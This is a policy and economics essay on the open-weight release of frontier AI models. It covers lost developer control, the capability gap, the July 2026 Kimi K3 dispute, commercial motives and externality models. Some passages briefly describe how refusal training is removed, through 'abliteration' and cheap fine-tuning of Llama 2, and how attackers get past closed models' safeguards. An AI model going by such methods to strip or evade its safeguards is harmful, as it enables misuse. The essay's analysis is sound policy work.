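# Open-weight release of frontier AI models: who gains and who bears the risk

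## What is an open-weight release, and what does it change?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights of a trained artificial intelligence model so that anyone can download, run and change it. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can use the model without needing anything further from the company that trained it.

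A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed cloud company controls. Customers send requests through a chat application or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and get answers back, but they never hold the weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's flagship GPT models work this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, sets out a scale of release options, from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, APIs and downloadable weights, to weights, training data and code that anyone may use without restriction.

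Only the most open releases match what programmers mean by "open source", though journalists and companies often apply the phrase to any model with downloadable weights. In ordinary software, open source means that developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and training code to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition, asks for. Licences vary too. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) noted that the French company Mistral attached a revenue condition to its Medium 3.5 model. These differences matter a good deal to scientists who want to know how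 a model came to behave as it does, but much less to the question of misuse, because a person needs only the weights to run and alter a model.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one on a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. It requires either the weights or a service through which the developer does it for the customer. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, requires neither, so a company with ordinary access to a closed model can copy part of its ability by collecting enough answers. Keeping weights private therefore slows the spread of a capability but does not entirely prevent it.

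### What a developer gives up

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's machines, so the developer can filter requests and answers, keep records and connect suspicious activity to an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those customers had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no requests to inspect or accounts to close.

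A host can also decide who gets which version. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than the related Fable 5.2, only to organisations that pass a verification programme or buy a particular security product. A developer that publishes weights can write an acceptable-use policy into the licence and train the model to refuse some requests, but these controls are weaker. The policy restrains only people who respect licences, and users have become practised at removing refusals. One common method, "abliteration", removes a model's tendency to refuse but keeps most of its abilities. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

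When someone discovers a flaw in a closed model, its host can replace the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version still have the flaw.

A developer can shut off a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 a US government export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, as the Japanese site @IT recounted in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites the episode as a reason to prefer open models, since businesses lost a tool they relied on without warning. Hugging Face or GitHub can take down an open-weight model's listing,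 which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can obtain a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted.

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, so even closed developers have imperfect control, though open developers have almost none. The largest open models are also hard to run. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Anyone without such equipment has to rent it or use a hosting company, which can monitor its customers much as a closed developer does. This gives some protection against amateurs, but less against a criminal group or state agency that can pay for hardware and choose where to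 rent it.

### How far behind open models are

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues caution that it is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each looks acceptable alone.

Any estimate of what an open-weight release changes has to start from how far open models trail the frontier, meaning the highest general capability available at the time. The research organisation Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines scores from many tests. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A capability that first appears behind a company's API therefore becomes downloadable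 about four months later.

Newer estimates are similar. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used a different method, comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, and estimated the gap at 4.4 months. On 30 November, Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, put it at two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

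These are averages over general tests, and the lag is longer in at least one field directly relevant to misuse. Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in a 16 October entry in its *Open-weight models* research. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that a joint assessment by the US and UK governments had judged Kimi K3 to be about six months behind American models in the same field. None of these figures measures biology separately. Hardware limits widen the gap further for anyone without a data centre. Tom's Hardware noted that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on one widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

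Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. These include Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which led the open models in Epoch's cyber comparison. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled 18.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in June 2026, more than any other model. Moonshot has since published the weights of a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same week that Mistral published those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Among American companies, OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight release since 2019, and Meta has released Muse Glimmer.

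Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, the newest large release, on 1 December. Amazon sells hosting for Ergo and ran most of the tests itself, so its results need some caution, but they show how much the gap between open and closed models depends on the task. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). The closed models led on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing work, where Astra scored 67.9 and Opus 61.2, against 35.7 for Kimi and 21.3 for Ergo. Amazon's comparison left out newer closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in November.

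### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At first it offered only hosted access and promised the weights for 27 July. Independent rankings placed the model third on one general index and second on another, though Moonshot conceded, according to Lawfare, that it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". It cost far less than comparable American models.

The announcement led officials in Washington to reconsider restricting Chinese open models, an idea they had already dropped. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against these models. Another proposal would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation blocked both, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).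 Now the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated stronger measures, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*. By the end of that week, the administration had taken a narrower public position, defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of having distilled Anthropic's model, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported.

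The industry responded with a public letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights widen access and competition, that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology in too few hands. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed, and Google and OpenAI, which had first abstained, joined over the following weekend. CBS News reported more than 70 companies, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products that run on open models.

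Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot posted the weights of K3. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but said it would do little about misuse, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of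 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The two sides agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Neither wanted a ban. The signatories wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, and Amodei likewise wrote that nobody can withdraw released weights. But the signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted developers to test for the harms before release, when they can still hold a model back.

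### The asymmetry argument

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers now bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their models create.

A developer that publishes weights gets its return fairly soon, in customers, influence or sales of something else. If somebody later uses a copy in a serious attack, most of the loss falls on victims who had no part in the decision, and the developer cannot cut the attacker off. Because the developer bears only a fraction of the possible harm, it may publish a model that someone who had to bear all the consequences would have kept closed or at least delayed. This can happen even if the developer acts in good faith and an attack is unlikely, but only if the release adds something to what attackers could already do and neither the law nor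 anything else makes the developer pay for the harm. Closed developers also impose risks on outsiders, but they keep some power to intervene once harm has begun. Open models also benefit researchers, small companies and the public in ways for which the developer never collects payment. The argument therefore supports restraint only for models whose expected harm to outsiders exceeds the expected benefit to outsiders.

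## What does a developer gain by giving a model away?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who sells access to it, which is the most direct way to recover the cost of training. Any company with enough computers can offer the same model to customers, usually without paying the developer anything. Nagle and Yue (2025) report in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that sixteen companies offered DeepSeek's open V3 on the OpenRouter marketplace, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered OpenAI's closed GPT-5. With so many sellers of the same product, the price falls towards the cost of running the computers, and little remains for the company that paid for the training. Most developers that release weights therefore hope to profit from something else.

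### Profits from another business

When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of its complements, the products they use with it. Cheaper flights bring hotels more guests, so a hotel owner would benefit if somebody gave flights away. A company that earns its money from advertising, chips or cloud computing has a similar reason to want AI models to cost little or nothing.

Meta makes its money from advertising and uses AI models inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If outsiders improve its models and many companies compete to run them cheaply, Meta's costs fall and it has less need to buy from a competitor. Meta launched Llama, a family of open-weight models, in 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for a company that sells access, Fortune (2025) reported. He said Llama had been downloaded one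 billion times by March 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, judged that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even as rivals earned more by selling access.

Meta then changed course twice in a year. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Llama had received a "middling reaction", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released the open Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. On 15 October it released an open version of Muse Spark, with 816 billion weights, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.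 Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) had warned that Meta could stop releasing models whenever it liked. Businesses that build on a company's open models have no assurance that the next one will be open too.

Nvidia sells the chips on which many of these models run, so it gains when more companies run their own models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a defensive motive. OpenAI and Anthropic are among Nvidia's largest customers, and both want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. If AI work were spread over many smaller companies, few could afford to build their own. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who discloses that he also works for Google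 DeepMind, makes the same point in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

Cloud companies rent out computers, and an open model gives customers something to run on them. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several smaller hosts all offer Meta's open Muse Spark through their cloud services. None of them paid to train it. Amazon did pay to train Ergo, and it earns money when customers run Ergo on its machines, though rival hosts can offer the model too. Microsoft has also had a stake in closed models. By April 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was selling OpenAI's closed models through its cloud.

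### Winning customers and a reputation

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no large advertising or chip business to protect. When they entered the market, many customers already used ChatGPT or Claude, and a low price gave those customers a reason to try something unfamiliar. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Chinese open models have typically lagged behind the best American ones but cost less. Publishing the weights can also attract customers whom a low price alone would not, such as a European bank that would never send its data to a server in China but can run the model on its own machines.

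These companies still sell hosted access, and they can arrange a short head start, such as Moonshot's eleven days with Kimi K3. But the direct income from open models has been small. Nagle and Yue estimated that in one week of September 2025, customers on OpenRouter spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. Other companies also host DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek may not have received all of the $76,000. OpenRouter handles only a small share of the market, so these sums are useful mainly for comparison.

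A strong open release also works as an advertisement. Engineers and investors can test the model, which matters more to a start-up than to Google. The value of that publicity is hard to estimate, and in China it may not be the main consideration. Artzi suspects that industrial policy is behind the rise of the Chinese open-model companies, but he concedes that outsiders cannot tell how much the state subsidizes them. If the subsidies are large, the government may consider a release worthwhile even when the company loses money on it.

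The remaining private gain comes later. If thousands of programmers build tools around one family of models, it becomes a kind of standard, and its next version has a ready market. Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure this gain in *Competing for the Future of AI*. In their economic model, a company first decides how open to make its AI model, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. Application developers then choose the AI model that would be most profitable for them, given its quality, its openness and the cost of using it. The company learns from what they build, improves the next version and so attracts more of them. Jamison and Yu fitted this economic model to data from Hugging Face and from companies' own documentation. They concluded that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, which suggests that companies release weights for the sake of later gains.

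Jamison and Yu call these estimates preliminary. An important limitation of their method is that it assumes companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, so it treats any shortfall in current returns as made up by future gains. It therefore cannot distinguish a shrewd investment from a release made to please a government or by misjudgement.

It is also unclear how much a developer can learn from copies it never sees, because users' prompts stay with whoever runs the downloaded model. Tan and colleagues describe such data as stranded across many separate organisations. The data is valuable to Meta, which offered customers of its closed Muse Spark 1.2 a version at 8% of the standard input price if they let it train future models on their prompts, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*.

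### Why the leading laboratories sell access instead

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by charging for API requests and subscriptions, and they have no comparable second business. If either published its best model, rivals could sell the same thing at little more than the cost of running it. *Meta Sparks A Price War* contrasts them with Meta and Google, which can cover losses on a model with advertising revenue. OpenAI was more open at first. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and PYMNTS dates its turn to proprietary models to Microsoft's $1 billion investment that year. When it returned to open release with gpt-oss in 2025, it kept its flagship model closed.

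A lead of a few months over free alternatives is worth a great deal of money. Nagle and Yue found that from May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took about 96% of the revenue. They cost roughly six times as much as open models, even though open models scored on average about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Open models have since become much more widely used on OpenRouter, with DeepSeek's V4 Flash in first place by June 2026, but the market for the best closed models has not collapsed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Claude, and that Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May.

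This suggests that a company has the most reason to publish weights when it is behind. Jamison and Yu cite a 2025 study by Habibi which found that the incentive to open a model may weaken as its quality approaches the frontier. Meta's return to open release, after its closed model had failed to catch the leaders, is consistent with that finding. A company leading the field would have much more revenue to lose. Commercial self-interest therefore tends to keep the best models closed for a while, but it does not stop a follower from publishing a comparable model a few months later.

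### Who would gain from restrictions

A free competitor limits what a closed laboratory can charge. According to Artzi, this is largely why OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models, which undermine the revenue investors expect when they value the companies so highly. Anthropic was preparing to go public when the dispute of July 2026 began. Both companies have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In July, Amodei asked for action against distillation and tighter controls on chip exports. These measures would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, whether or not they improved safety.

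Meta's requests follow its interests just as closely. Zuckerberg's August essay asked for fewer American restrictions on training data for open models, legal protection for distillation, and continued controls on chip exports, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). The first two would make open models cheaper to build. The third would hold back Chinese companies, Meta's main rivals in open models.

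Other parties also have an interest in open models. Artzi admits that academics, including himself, need them for their research. Replit, which signed the July letter, sells software tools that run on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which the whole industry would welcome given what companies now spend on AI.

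But commercial interest does not predict every position. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, yet they signed the letter. Forlini thinks OpenAI signed because it feared a government that decides which models companies may offer, after it had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Amodei opposed a ban that Anthropic stood to gain from. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make an argument wrong. Anthropic would profit from limits on open models even if its warnings were correct, as Nvidia would from open release even if that were perfectly safe.

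### What users gain

Open release also benefits the people who use the models, which opponents overlook if they say that it privatises the gains and socialises the losses. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the European online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, and Revolut says that its coding costs fell by 90%. The lower spending is a true saving only if the engineers get as much done as before. The German software company SAP has also replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open ones, and nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consultancy Capgemini that they planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

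Nagle and Yue estimated the saving for the whole market. They looked for closed models that cost more than an open alternative and scored worse on standard tests. By switching, customers on OpenRouter would have saved between 57% and 80% of all spending. Nagle and Yue applied a middle figure of about 70% to an outside estimate of $35.1 billion for the total market, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other assumptions gave savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

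This is an estimate of savings that customers *could* have made. When Nagle and Yue reversed the exercise and moved existing users of open models to closed ones, they valued what open models already provided at only $350 million to $1.23 billion. They also extrapolated the larger estimate from a marketplace with just under 1% of total usage, and assumed that only price and test scores matter. Some customers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as trust in a supplier or the trouble of switching, and Nagle and Yue could not distinguish them from customers who didn't know about the alternatives. But they also left out the value of fine-tuning and of what other developers learn from open models, which they think may be larger still.

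*Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) discloses that Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and that Meta commissioned the foundation's research arm to do an earlier study of the benefits of open-source AI.

Even a correct estimate of customers' savings would overstate the benefit to society, because much of what Revolut saves is revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI lose. Society is better off where the open model does the same job with less computing, or where a low price lets people do useful work they could not otherwise have afforded. The closed companies' revenue also helps pay for research, and if open developers have distilled closed models, as Anthropic alleges, some of the cheap models depend on that spending. Artzi asks who would fund the training if the revenue disappeared.

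Open-source software shows that a free product can be worth far more than its makers put in. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that the most widely used open-source programs would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite but are worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use them, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2025). The $8.8 trillion figure assumes that each firm would have to write its own replacement. In practice, many would share the work or buy a commercial product, so losing the software would probably cost them less. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports a wide range of estimates, from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

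The comparison with ordinary software is also limited by running costs. An extra user of a finished program costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from a large model takes expensive computing. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" without the hardware and engineers to run them. With those resources, a large bank can fine-tune a model on its records while keeping them on its own machines. A small business is more likely to benefit from competition among companies that host models, which lowers its bill but leaves its data on somebody else's computers.

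The developer's gain is private, and companies such as Meta, Moonshot and Amazon each decide whether to publish a model based on the return they expect for themselves. That return is only part of the total gain. The rest goes to customers, hosts and other developers, most of whom pay the original developer nothing, and few of whom are especially likely to be harmed if somebody misuses the model.

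## Why would a developer release a model that is bad for society?

A release can be profitable for its developer and still leave society worse off. This can happen when the developer decides alone, keeps what it gains, bears only a small part of any harm and cannot take the model back.

### Who decides and who pays

The developer decides whether to release a model, and its customers, its competitors and the people an attack might hurt have no say. Governments sometimes get involved, as American officials did before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers still largely set their own standards. OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model since GPT-2, citing safety concerns, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) took the delay as a sign that safety testing before release was becoming a norm. But the delay was voluntary, and a company under more pressure from competitors could have released its model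 without waiting.

The developer also gains customers, reputation and sales of other products from a release. Jamison and Yu concluded that developers publish mainly for later gains. If so, they have some reason to care what happens after a release, because a disaster traced to a model could drive away the programmers who build on it. But the developer risks only its own future income, which may be tiny compared with what the victims lose.

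A developer may release a model that is bad for society because most of the harm falls on other people. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) use cyberattacks as an example. When a company releases a model that makes attacks easier, the victims suffer direct losses, and they and others spend more on lawyers, insurance and security. Faivre and Cen argue that companies do not fully count these costs when they decide whether to release a model, and they see a case for taxing AI. They do not estimate what share of the costs developers bear.

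Few people dispute that a release is permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) both call it irreversible. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues for more capable open models, concedes that withdrawal may be impossible.

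Testing before release does not fully solve this problem, because people can alter the model afterwards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a safety evaluation applies only to the version tested. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. The altered model might have failed the tests that the original passed, but nobody has to repeat those tests before using it. Toh and Jain, who work for the SAFE AI Foundation, want regulators to control access to the most capable models.

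### What the developer counts and what society counts

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses the difference as two formulas. A laboratory already has a model with both helpful and harmful uses, and it chooses a release policy, r. It can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with very few restrictions. A laboratory that considers only its own interests chooses the policy with the highest value of

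U(r) = πᵣ − χJᵣ

U(r) is the value of release policy r to the laboratory, and πᵣ is the laboratory's profit under that policy. Jᵣ is the policy's expected harm to everyone, now and in the future. The laboratory bears only a share χ of that harm, where χ is between 0 and 1.

Society would choose the policy with the highest value of

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [bᵣ(t) − Hᵣ(t)] dt − Iᵣ

W(r) is the policy's value to everyone. At each time t, bᵣ(t) is the rate at which people benefit and Hᵣ(t) is the rate of expected harm. The integral adds up benefit minus harm over all future time. The factor e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later benefits and harms, and the discount rate, ρ (rho), determines how much less. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.35 a year, a dollar of harm a year from now counts as about 70 cents today. Jᵣ in the laboratory's formula is the same kind of sum for harm alone. Iᵣ is a one-time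 loss for damage that arises because nobody can recall the copies, excluding any already counted in Hᵣ(t).

If people benefit at a constant rate, society's formula simplifies to bᵣ/ρ − Jᵣ − Iᵣ. The laboratory counts only its own profit instead of everyone's benefits (bᵣ/ρ), and it subtracts only a fraction of the harm (Jᵣ) and none of the irreversible loss (Iᵣ).

Commey counts privacy, competition, local control and the ability to inspect a model or move it to another supplier among the benefits. The July letter Microsoft published adds rivalry among cloud, chip and application companies. These benefits should count if they are real, even though many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in them. Commey also allows for irreversible losses from closed models, for example if someone breaks into the company that hosts one or a government takes control of it.

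### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a developer gains $200 million by publishing a model's weights rather than keeping them private, and users gain another $200 million. Publishing also creates a 0.1% chance that somebody uses the model to cause $500 billion of harm that would not otherwise have happened, including any irreversible loss.

The expected harm is 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million. The developer bears 2% of that, or $10 million, so its expected net gain is $190 million. Society as a whole gains $400 million but has an expected loss of $500 million, so it is $100 million worse off on average. If the disaster happened, the developer's 2% would be $10 billion. A small company could not pay that much, so its true share would be less than 2%.

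If users instead gain $600 million and nothing else changes, the developer still expects to gain $190 million, but society expects to gain $300 million. Publishing the model is then the right decision, even though an externality still exists because other people bear 98% of the expected harm. Showing that the developer bears little of the harm is therefore not enough to show that a release is a mistake. The harm to other people must also exceed their benefits and the developer's own gain combined.

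Making the developer pay for all the harm would not always lead to the right decision either. In the second version, a developer that bore the full $500 million would expect to lose $300 million, because it collects only a quarter of the benefit. It would then withhold a model that society should want. With these figures, the developer publishes in both versions if it bears less than 40% of the harm and in neither if it bears more, so no fixed share would make it withhold the first model and publish the second.

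The developer may also have too little reason to find out how dangerous its model is. Suppose the 0.1% in the second version is an average of two possibilities. Nine times in ten the model is harmless, and one time in ten it has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. A test that distinguished the two would be worth up to $420 million to society, because one time in ten it would prevent a release with an expected loss of $4.2 billion. But the developer would still expect to make $100 million by publishing the dangerous model. It would publish whatever the result, so the test has no commercial value to the developer.

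What developers do before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the host of a closed model can still respond to early misuse. For that reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) particularly emphasizes the pre-release stage.

### When keeping a model closed is the mistake

Commercial incentives can also make a laboratory too restrictive. Commey notes that closed access protects subscription income, keeps users dependent and gives the laboratory data about how they use the model. The laboratory gets all of this even if keeping the weights private makes nobody safer. If it ignores the benefits of release to others, it may keep a model closed when releasing it would be better for society.

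Suppose that publishing a much safer model would cost its developer $200 million in lost subscriptions, bring users $450 million in benefits and add $50 million in expected harm. Society would be $200 million better off, but the developer would keep the model closed. The developer may well say it is being cautious, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or income was the real reason.

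Anthropic has an incentive to keep its models closed, whether or not it acts on it. In his July statement, Dario Amodei agreed with the industry letter that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has little to gain from providing those benefits itself. Commey concludes that a developer's own ranking of the options is a poor guide to what is best for society, and this applies to open and closed developers alike.

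Openness could even reduce one externality, the risk that racing leads developers to lose control of increasingly capable systems. Gan (2026) studies this risk in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each laboratory gains by going faster but bears only part of the added risk. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much computing they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this ideal, since they come late and laboratories keep some research private. The calculation also leaves out the misuse of published weights, so it doesn't estimate whether slower development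 would make up for that risk.

### Why one mistaken developer is enough

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, they could still release harmful models too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations where any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on its own judgement, the action happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it is worthwhile. Harmful actions are therefore taken too often, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

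One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. It made no difference that others had decided against importing rabbits.

Suppose that five developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each considers the question honestly, but has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 67%. With ten developers, it would be about 89%. In general, with N developers who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

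In practice, N includes only developers that have a comparable model and might publish it. A laboratory that depends on selling access would probably keep its model closed even if it thought release was safe. But open models trail closed ones by only a few months on average, so the number of developers able to publish a model with a given capability grows quickly after that capability first appears. A company that expects to profit from a release may also be more inclined to believe it is safe, which makes the problem worse.

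However, the developers' mistakes may not be independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release falls to 20%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the related point that forecasters who consult the same few AI models may have only as many separate opinions as there are models, however many forecasters there are. If the five developers effectively made two independent judgements, the chance would be 36%.

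But shared mistakes are also harder to catch. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a release, a majority vote would wrongly approve it only about 6% of the time. If they all made the same mistake, the vote would wrongly approve it 20% of the time, as often as a single developer would. Common safety tests could therefore make a lone reckless release less likely, but they would also make it less likely that anyone noticed a flaw in the tests.

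Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or follow an existing law. They could also demand stronger evidence before acting, and should raise that standard as the number of people able to act increases. Each of these remedies has problems when applied to AI models. Competitors may not want to share evidence, and a vote among developers would leave out the people who bear most of the risk. National laws can restrain the developers in one country, but the country that views release most favourably may still allow it.

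The strongest objection to this proposal is that people who defied their colleagues have sometimes done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also recognise that the curse can work in reverse. If any one of five reviewers could veto a release, the most pessimistic would decide, and too many beneficial models would stay closed.

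### The numbers nobody has

Some of the quantities in the externality argument are partly known. A developer forecasts what a release will earn, and Nagle and Yue have estimated users' savings, though their range is wide. The share of harm that developers bear is much less certain, and Commey gives no value for it. Nobody knows how often developers misjudge the safety of a release, or how much their mistakes coincide.

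The expected harm is even harder to estimate. Faivre and Cen point out that it is difficult to forecast which capabilities people will misuse, and who will do it. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Two concern attackers: how long sophisticated groups would need to get a comparable model by other means, and how much harm would come from less skilled people who could act only because the weights were public. The other four concern defenders: the time and cost of getting a suitable model, the time it takes to turn access into working protection, how much more protection broad participation would produce, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. Commey's calculations assume values for all six, and each of the four release policies comes out best under some of those values.

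In the first version of the invented example, society benefits from the release if the chance of disaster is below 0.08%, and in the second if it is below 0.16%. No one can reliably tell those two figures apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened. But the developer expects to profit at any chance up to 2%, so between 0.16% and 2% it would expect to profit from a release that would be bad for society in both versions. Even a rough estimate of the risk could therefore sometimes be enough to show that the developer's incentives were wrong.

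## Is open release like selling tobacco or emitting carbon?

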